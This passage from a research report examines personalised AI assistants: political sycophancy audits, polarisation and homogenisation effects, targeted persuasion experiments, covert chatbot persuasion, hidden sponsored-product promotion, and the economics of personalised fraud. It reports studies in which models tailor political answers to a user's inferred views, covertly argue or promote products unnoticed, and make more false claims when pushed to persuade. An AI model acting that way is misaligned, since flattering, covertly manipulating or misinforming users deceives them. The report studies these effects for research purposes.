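| Their own view, unchanged (b = 0) | 1.00 |
| Their own view, exaggerated by half (b = 0.5) | 1.10 |

Giving every user the same default answers risks making their opinions more uniform, while mirroring each user's views risks dividing them. Mirroring widens the differences between users only if the assistant takes positions more extreme than their own. If it just repeats each user's view, the spread of opinion stays the same, and if it only leans towards that view, it can still bring people closer together.

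People's opinions can become more alike without becoming more moderate or accurate. If the shared answer lies at +3, opinions move closer together but their average shifts to +0.3. If liberals and conservatives choose different assistants, each group converges on its own assistant's answer. The gap between the groups then grows only if the two answers are further apart than the groups' average opinions were.

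If a and b stayed constant, ten conversations would cut the variance to 0.12 times its original value in the first row and raise it to 2.65 times in the last. In practice, people would probably move less each time as the arguments became familiar. The model also omits certainty, hostility, facts and conversations between people.

### Do assistants change political answers for a known user?

Models often change their answers when told a user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) asked six models the same survey questions while varying the asker's stated identity. On the 500 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, when the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and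 rose to 85–93% for a progressive Democrat.

The shift for progressives may be smaller because the models already treat an unknown user as likely to be progressive. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time even when no identity was stated. An answer given without a profile may therefore already be tailored to an imagined user, which makes it an imperfect baseline. People also don't usually talk to chatbots through survey questions with fixed options.

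Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, came closer to ordinary use with 7,500 scripted conversations. The user chatted about an issue for several turns, revealing an opinion along the way, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 10. An answer that described both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal. On abortion, the six systems behaved very differently:

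| System | Answers that took no position | Estimated gap between answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | Nothing to measure |

The gaps are measured only from answers that took a position, so for every system except GPT-5.5 they come from a small and possibly unusual share of the conversations. Systems can also refuse some groups of users more often than others. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time but almost never answered anyone else.

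Five of the six systems gave every user firm answers on climate change and Nazism, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics more than the others did. All six adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, which shows that they can adapt, so their firmness on other subjects probably reflects how developers trained or instructed them. That firmness could change with the next version, as it did between two releases of Grok. The newer release stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

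A model can also respond to a political label without knowing what the user thinks about the question. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, giving them a description of the user's political type, a stated opinion, both or neither. The models that shifted most in response to opinions did not necessarily shift most in response to labels. Deleting a user's opinions from an assistant's memory might therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy if the memory still describes the user as a conservative. In Timoneda's conversations, Grok also leaned towards the user's side on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before.

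Most of these experiments put the user's politics in the current conversation, but stored information can also affect answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT the remarks of invented people through its memory and custom instructions. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when the remarks leaned Republican, and "democracy" and "global" more often when they leaned Democratic. A difference in vocabulary is much weaker evidence of tailoring than a change of position.

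### Do agreeable answers make people more extreme?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to a chatbot, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, which validated people's views, made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect, but people enjoyed them less and thought they were highly biased, while they thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased.

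In the third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. Users' attitudes changed mostly because of the one-sided facts, and they enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation. A developer who removed the validation but left the one-sided facts might therefore make the chatbot less pleasant without making it much less polarising.

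Researchers had told these chatbots to be sycophantic. The same experiments found that standard models had no effect, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which reports a further experiment that helps to explain why. In that experiment, 1,510 American adults each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing, or rating an economic policy. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to their decision.

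The standard chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, 77% of its considerations supported the user and this narrowing largely disappeared, though the gap still didn't grow. In terms of the model above, the standard chatbot behaved as if b were negative, because it raised enough opposing considerations to moderate users' choices.

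This result surprised most experts, as 82.3% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people apart. The chatbot also made people's answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which suggests that they learned from it. However, the estimate falls to 0.13 standard deviations when the three yes-or-no tasks are scored differently, and few of the tasks were political. People may give up a first thought about how to split three dollars more readily than a belief about abortion.

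Another experiment, this one on politics, found that a chatbot could weaken people's confidence in their views but not strengthen it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen their views on a current issue, weaken them, or discuss something non-political. The fall in confidence lasted for up to 21 days. Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, which apparently describes the same experiment, puts the fall at about 4 percentage points. Such a fall is an improvement only if people were more confident than their reasons justified.

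This result is hard to reconcile with the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. People who began almost certain had little room to become more so, and GPT-4 may have supplied fewer one-sided facts than the newer models did, but both explanations are guesses. In both experiments, conversations with a chatbot could reduce certainty. The results differ on whether a supportive chatbot raises it.

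Unlike these experiments, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) compared a personalised chatbot with a standard one. Its 266 participants either debated a controversial topic with one of the chatbots or read a fixed statement. On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot's position moved by 1.20 points and the personalised one's by 1.46, mainly towards the user. The users' own opinions barely changed, moving 0.12 points more with the standard chatbot and 0.18 more with the personalised one than the opinions of people who only read a statement. Either difference could be due to chance.

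Personalisation therefore seemed to make the chatbot easier to persuade, with no clear effect on people's opinions. However, the experiment covered only one debate and could have missed an opinion change of up to about a third of a point. People also noticed much less change in the chatbot's position than had occurred. Over many conversations, they might mistake a chatbot they had persuaded for an independent source that agreed with them.

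Making assistants more argumentative would not necessarily reduce polarisation. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), based on conversations with 336 people, suggests that those with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. This exploratory finding conflicts with the average effect that Rathje and colleagues found.

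### From individuals to parties

Chatbots may change many people's political views without moving the parties further apart. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 language-model conversations with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policies with one another using balanced briefing material. Of the people who discussed US political issues with a model, 44% said it had changed their views. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican stayed about the same (+0.03), whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 in the deliberative polls. People who discussed the issues with a model may therefore have missed a benefit of discussing them with one another.

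What people publish shows more signs of division. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared comments on one platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Comments from liberal users moved further left and those from conservative users further right. The effect was weaker among the most active users. Their writing showed fewer signs of AI assistance, and they became less hostile.

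The proposed explanation is that comments written with a model lean towards the posts they answer. This strengthens agreement between people on the same side and softens arguments across party lines, but the first effect is larger. The model would not need a stored profile to do this, because it can infer which way to lean from the post. Such comments also do not show that users' beliefs changed, since a model may write a more extreme comment than its user would have.

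Hostility depends partly on whom people think they are talking to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people had short conversations with chatbots that appeared to belong to their own party or the opposing one. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, they felt warmer towards that party. When one from their own party disagreed, polarisation also fell, but mainly because they felt less warm towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. An assistant that always mirrored its user's views would never expose them to disagreement from an ally.

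### Do chatbots draw people towards expert opinion?

The opposite prediction is that chatbots will make politics more moderate, because their answers stay close to mainstream expertise. Burn-Murdoch (2026) tested this for the Financial Times in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, using survey data on people's political beliefs. Grok nudged conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. On average, all four drew committed partisans away from the most extreme positions, even when the chatbot knew the person's politics.

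An article in UnHerd objected that the analysis used language models to play the users. It also pointed out that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by weighting their original view at 80% and the chatbot's answer at 20%, which amounts to setting a = 0.2 in the model above. The analysis provides evidence that chatbots give more moderate answers than committed partisans would, but it assumes that users move towards those answers.

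People's views can still converge when a chatbot is sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved closer together after talking to one. Timoneda's results also suggest that assistants follow expert consensus where it exists, at least in direct answers. The systems tailored their positions most on questions of values such as abortion, where there is no such consensus.

### When everyone writes the same way

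Shared answers carry the opposite risk, that people's work becomes too similar, and the clearest evidence comes from writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one tuned on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike when they used the tuned model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a similar finding by Doshi and Hauser for fiction, where ideas from a model made individual stories better but also more similar to one another. Because each writer benefits, none has a reason to stop using the model, and only someone who read many of the stories would notice the loss of variety.

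The effect may extend to what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy users of the model produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Participants with access chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have left more of the writing to it. A neutral essay also doesn't prove that its writer's own views have become neutral.

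A second test avoided self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions in various directions, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction. The models altered the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. In one case, a model turned a clear statement that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks into a muddled statement that they did.

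Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports research from 2026 in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions.

Personalisation might reduce this uniformity by preserving each person's style and opinions. But style and opinions can change independently. An analysis of 880,000 texts, cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that writing became more uniform while its core content stayed the same. People could therefore write more alike while disagreeing as much as before, and an assistant that learned someone's politics but not their writing style would encourage this.

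### Do people still share the same facts?

An assistant can give every user the same verdict but describe the evidence differently to each. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to simulate users with various political views, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users on different sides and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

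This doesn't necessarily contradict the firm answers that Timoneda found on climate change. A developer can more easily train a model to give one answer to a direct question than control every source it recommends and every "probably" it adds. Those smaller choices could matter more for common ground, because a recommended news source will keep supplying facts after the conversation ends.

Personalised models may also make more mistakes. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that a user's history could lead a model to give false answers to factual questions, and that simulated users learned less accurately from a personalised model than from a standard one. If the errors differ between users, people will hold less accurate beliefs and agree on fewer facts. Real users might notice some of the errors, since they can check other sources.

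The best evidence from real users is more encouraging, but it concerns ordinary chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people in the UK who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as those who used a search engine. Telling the chatbots to be sycophantic or persuasive made no difference to the beliefs people formed. These trials measured how much each person learned, so they cannot show whether people learned the same things.

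### What the Facebook and Instagram experiments found

The fear of filter bubbles is older than chatbots, and researchers tested it during the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 consenting users. After three months, the change had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, ideological extremity or belief in false claims.

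Two related experiments by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) also found no significant effect on polarisation. One replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with posts in chronological order (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The other removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*). Without reshares, people saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not change.

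These results give reason not to assume that one-sided information leads to extreme opinions, but they do not show that feeds are harmless over the long run. Three months is a short time, most Americans had firm views by the autumn of 2020, and the participants still lived among people with ordinary feeds. Changing a few feeds also could not reverse any effects that years of social media had already had on parties, newspapers and friends.

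Chatbots differ from social media feeds in ways that could make them more or less polarising. Other people can see, share and correct the public posts in a feed, but nobody else sees what a chatbot writes for one person. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a future in which a woman adores a novelist no one else has heard of, because a system invented him for her alone. But there is less reason for a chatbot to show people their opponents at their worst, and people can ask it for the other side of an argument. We therefore cannot infer from the Facebook results whether personalised chatbots polarise people.

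### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to an assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, or no assistant, and follow them for at least a year. It would measure each person's opinions and certainty, the gap between the parties' average opinions, hostility towards the other party, and how many facts people on opposite sides both knew. Assigning whole towns would be better than assigning individuals, because friends and neighbours share what they learn.

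It would have to be large. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations in the gap between two equally large parties. Even if they assign individuals, each version of the assistant needs about

8 × (2.8/0.1)² ≈ 6,300 people,

where 2.8 is the usual allowance for chance at that level of reliability. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce the number, while assigning whole towns would raise it. Jiang and colleagues had fewer than 100 people in each group.

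Companies could answer part of the question sooner by comparing what their assistants tell different users who ask the same thing. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark, tests whether a model gives consistent facts to different demographic groups. It uses simulated users, and only the companies can run such a comparison with the memories their assistants store about real users. The companies would need to compare the facts, sources and omissions in each answer as well as its conclusion.

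Under the sorting rule, more extreme opinions are not a new harm, because a sycophantic chatbot can produce them from what someone says in a single conversation. Many models lean further towards a user's views when they know the user's politics, so personalisation could plausibly amplify this harm, but the one experiment that compared personalised and standard chatbots found no significant change in people's opinions. Researchers have not measured how personalisation affects the distance between parties. The harm of uniformity comes from shared defaults, so personalisation might reduce it.

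The loss of common ground is the best candidate for a new harm, although, like unequal advice, it is new only in comparison with an unpersonalised assistant. Newspapers and feeds have long given their audiences different facts. However, people can buy a newspaper to see what the other side is reading, but cannot look up what an assistant told a neighbour.

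## Targeted persuasion and other misuse

An assistant can shift people's views without anyone planning it, but someone can also use it deliberately to influence what users believe or buy. They could use personal data to work out which argument, tone or moment is most likely to persuade a person, then deliver the message through an assistant that person trusts.

Marta's assistant has recorded that she works nights, is paying off a loan and has been feeling low since the spring. The company that provides the assistant could make it argue against a law the company opposes whenever she brings up politics. A lender could pay for the assistant to recommend its loans after a bad shift, and a political campaign could also pay to reach her through the assistant. A criminal who obtained the stored details could write to her posing as her hospital's payroll office.

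The provider has the most user data and controls every answer. Training on users' ratings can also make its model manipulative even if nobody intended it. Advertisers and campaigns can usually use only what the provider sells them. Criminals have to buy or steal the data, but they have no reputation to protect.

Persuasion is not harmful in itself. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them.

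### When tailoring can work

Tailoring helps a persuader only if different people respond best to different messages, and if the data show who responds to what. Take two arguments for the same policy, with invented numbers. Half of the audience would move 9.5 points towards the policy after hearing the first argument and 7.5 points after hearing the second. For the other half it is the other way round. A persuader who sends everyone the same argument moves opinion by 8.5 points on average. One who picks the better argument for a share p of the audience moves it by

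9.5p + 7.5(1 − p) = 7.5 + 2p.

With perfect information the average is 9.5 points, a gain of 1. The gain falls to 0.4 points if the data identify the better argument for 70% of people, and to zero at 50%. Below 50%, tailoring lowers the average. A persuader therefore gains little from a detailed profile if people mostly find the same arguments convincing.

### The largest experiment

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much tailoring adds to persuasion. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after.

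The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such data along with demographic details, or used a reward model that took the person's data into account when it chose between possible replies. Across all three, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered more:

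| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model data about the user | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model trained to predict persuasion (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
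| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The baselines differ between rows, so the table gives only a rough ranking. In relative terms, changes to post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the prompt raised it by up to 27%.

Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. But models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

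Later experiments support the view that evidence makes chatbots more persuasive, but not that adding more claims always helps. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade. Asking for short answers cut the number of claims by a third with no detectable loss of effect. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the information prompt Hackenburg and colleagues had used made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

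Chen and colleagues also compared models with real campaign advertising. A conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. The models did not need personal data to outperform the video.

### Do the smaller studies disagree?

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools. GPT-4 argued against people's views using a generic message, a message tailored to their traits and beliefs, or one of two kinds of conversation. Most of these shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. However, the experiments could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points and would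 almost certainly have missed a gain of 0.43, so their result is compatible with that of the larger experiment.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the study people most often cite for the opposite view. Its 900 participants held ten-minute debates against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it. GPT-4 without the information was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

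It is unclear whether the personal data made the difference. The original article concluded that it did, but in September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* to the comparison behind that conclusion, between GPT-4 with and without the data. The corrected odds were 48.7% higher with personal data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. With 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, the study was too small to tell whether tailoring had a large benefit or none.

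The lack of a comparison group has misled researchers about personalisation before. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers, the difference between the groups was not significant.

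An experiment by Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring can make a model less persuasive. They asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for an imaginary flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. For some people it explained the arguments through analogies with their job, studies or hobbies, for some it was warm, with praise and emojis, and for some it did both. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either the analogies or the warmth alone made it less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. In every condition, most people who had approved the budget changed their minds.

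These explicit references to someone's background ("based on your background in nursing") may have seemed forced, and a subtler system might do better. The accuracy of the profile matters too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that tailored appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse. A study that compared only correct and incorrect profiles would therefore overstate the effect of tailoring.

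### What better data might add

Most of these experiments used a few facts collected just before a conversation. A person's age and party may be poor predictors of which arguments they find convincing. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage from demographic tailoring with GPT-4. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 might misjudge what particular groups believe, or that the same argument on an issue might work best for most people. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they stressed that a gain could still appear with later models or other methods.

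Language models may be able to use psychological data to target persuasion. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements to suit people's personalities. In one study, it wrote each of 297 people an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, based on personality tests they had taken months earlier. According to a summary in *Tailored to you* by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), matched messages across the whole project influenced people more than unmatched ones, including in how much they were willing to pay.

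How much tailoring helps a persuader may depend as much on the kind of decision as on the data. On a fixed political issue, the persuader has to defend one position, so tailoring can change only the arguments. A seller with a large catalogue can also change what to offer. People differ much more in which holiday they would enjoy than in which argument for a minimum wage makes sense to them, so tailoring is worth more to the seller.

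An assistant that has talked to Marta for a year could have even better data, including which reasons she accepted, when she was tired and what changed her mind. Researchers have started to build similar systems. *MERIT* (2026) keeps separate memories of a persona's past conversations, current receptiveness, concessions and responses to each persuasive strategy, and links them across years. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies adaptation to bodily signals. Its 24 participants argued with a chatbot in virtual reality, using a headset that could record their heart rate and pupil size. That sample is far too small to detect gains like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

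Personalisation could also make an assistant more persuasive by making people trust it more, but the evidence for this is weak. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, a profile of the user from a survey, or neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A familiar assistant may be persuasive mainly because people are used to it.

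### Eight weeks of covert argument

In the experiments so far, people had conversations designed to change their minds. A provider that wanted to influence users secretly would have to wait for the subject to come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this approach with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

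Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

People may have heard very few covert arguments, so the comparison does not show that such arguments are weaker. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. But a real provider would also have few chances to make covert arguments, though it would have more on a subject that users raise often. A shift of 1 point could still matter in a close vote if it occurred across most of the electorate. The experiment covered only one policy.

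How long persuasion lasts is also uncertain. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a steeper decline. The models it tested initially shifted opinions by 12.9 points, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, 1.9 points of the models' effect remained and the human effect was no longer detectable. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgements that grew slightly stronger over two weeks.

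Evidence from real campaigns is thin. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if models are as persuasive as experiments suggest, their influence should be visible in the world, and that so far it isn't. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Analysts told NHPR that the advertisements had not swayed voters as intended (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). Many of the candidates they supported lost, though those candidates might have lost by more without them. Most of the advertisements were videos for a general audience, so they are a poor test of personalised conversation. NHPR adds that the data that companies gathered in 2026 may help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences.

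### Advertising inside an assistant

Selling is easier than political persuasion in one respect, because the user has often come to buy something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading models. They had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book 20% of the time.

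| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

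Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot promoted particular books. People who had talked to a promoting chatbot seemed content with the results, and kept their book about as often as the others when they could exchange it for a dollar. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce sales. Political experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent weakened its effect on all 60 UK policy issues tested, by at least 2 points each, while a simple label did little. But in *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference to how much a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Perhaps a warning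 makes people discount a one-sided case but not evidence they find convincing. If so, it may do little to stop someone buying a book that sounds good.

The shopping experiment did not vary what the chatbot had stored about people, so it cannot show how much more persuasive a user profile would make it. A profile would probably make more difference here than in politics, because tastes in books differ widely and the chatbot could use it to pick the sponsored book that a reader is most likely to accept. The reader might also get a book they like better. The harm is greater with products such as loans, where the buyer can't easily judge the quality and a profile may reveal that they are short of money.

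### Personalised fraud

Experiments on whether personalised messages change people's opinions are a poor guide to fraud, because a fraudster only needs to convince Marta that a request is genuine, not change her views. A message that mentions her ward, her manager and last week's shift change looks as if it comes from the hospital, even if its argument is no better than a generic one, although a wrong detail would show that it was fake.

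The influence does not have to last either, since a fraudster needs only one payment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, models persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving away part of a small bonus is still very different from sending savings to a stranger.

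Language models probably matter to fraud mostly through cost. If a message costs c to prepare, succeeds with probability p and brings in R, it pays when

p > c / R.

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $500. If someone has to spend $20 worth of time researching each victim, more than 4% of messages must succeed for the fraud to make a profit. If a model can do the same work for 10 cents, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Tailored fraud then becomes profitable against people with too little money to have been worth targeting before, even if the messages are no more convincing than those a person would write.

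A language model's memory gives fraudsters another source of personal details, since a stolen account may contain a summary of the user's health, family and finances. Testing whether this makes fraud more effective would require counting payments or disclosed passwords instead of measuring opinions.

### How much of the fear is justified?

There is good evidence that language models can persuade people, at least in conversations people agree to have, but fears about political micro-targeting are mostly not well supported. In the largest experiment, using data about the user added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about a twentieth. Political persuasion is therefore an amplified harm under the sorting rule, but only slightly. Deleting every user profile would leave almost all of the models' persuasive power intact. Rules against false claims, or against secretly instructing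 an assistant to take a side, would address more of it.

This conclusion applies to demographic facts, stated opinions and short conversations. None of the experiments tested whether an assistant with months of memories about someone is more persuasive than the same assistant without them. The shopping experiment also did not measure how user profiles affect advertising. Advertising and fraud offer more scope for tailoring than a debate on a fixed issue, and personalisation could plausibly make these old harms much worse.

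One political harm does depend on treating people differently. A campaign's chatbot could promise Marta higher pay for nurses and promise her neighbour cuts in public spending. Voters would not notice the contradiction unless they shared their conversations. Candidates have always told different audiences different things, so this harm, like unequal advice, is new only in comparison with a chatbot that tells everyone the same thing.

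## Effects on work, access and energy use

The effects of personalisation on jobs, access and energy use are harder to isolate than its effects on persuasion. Researchers can test persuasion by running the same conversation with and without a user profile, but they have no such comparison for a whole labour market or electricity grid, so they cannot easily separate the effects of personalisation from those of AI in general. The unpaid work of giving feedback also raises a question of fairness, because some groups probably have to do more of it than others.

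### Two opposite worries about access

Kirk and colleagues give two reasons why personalised models could widen the gap between rich and poor. People who cannot afford or access them might miss out on benefits, particularly in education and health. Alternatively, if the models are cheaper but worse than human services, poorer people might have to rely on them while others keep their tutors and doctors. Both could happen to the same person, such as someone who can't afford the best assistant and whose clinic has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot.

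Most people who use chatbots don't pay for them. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, but according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026), only about 3% of the bank's households pay for AI services. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* puts the share at about 2% of all US households, using data from PNC, another bank. People with higher incomes are more likely to pay. Consumer Edge, a company that analyses card spending, found that about 5% of cardholders with incomes above $150,000 paid for AI in early 2026, compared with 2.4–3.7% in the lower income groups. A typical $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, which is 0.2% of an income of $125,000 but 1% of an income of $24,000. The bank and card figures leave out people whose employers pay.

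Paying users tend to get better memory, and get it sooner. In June 2026 OpenAI released its new memory system to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to free users over the following weeks. Paying users already had an earlier version. OpenAI said it could offer free users a good enough version only after cutting the computing power needed to about a fifth. It also planned to give paying users more memory capacity. CBS News lists more memory among the benefits of Claude's $17 plan.

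It isn't clear how much free users lose by this. Memory matters more to someone managing a long illness than to someone with an occasional question, but it tends to make models more sycophantic. Differences between companies may matter as much as differences between plans. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* describes a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. In it, 80% of American adults who used Claude lived in households earning more than $100,000, compared with 37% of those who used Meta AI. If one assistant gives better advice than another, the quality of advice people get will vary with income.

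None of this addresses the second worry, that people will lose access to human experts, because subscription data only show who buys AI. Personalisation could make that loss more likely, since a clinic can more easily justify replacing its advice line with a chatbot that has access to each patient's history. A chatbot may be a poor replacement for patients who could speak to a nurse, but a great improvement for those who never could. To measure the loss, researchers would need to follow people whose clinics or schools introduced such systems and record how often they still saw a professional.

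This report classes unequal access as an existing harm because people can also lack access to an unpersonalised assistant. Companies amplify it if they reserve useful memory features for paying users, but nobody seems to have measured how much those features benefit people on different incomes.

### Who gets worse answers

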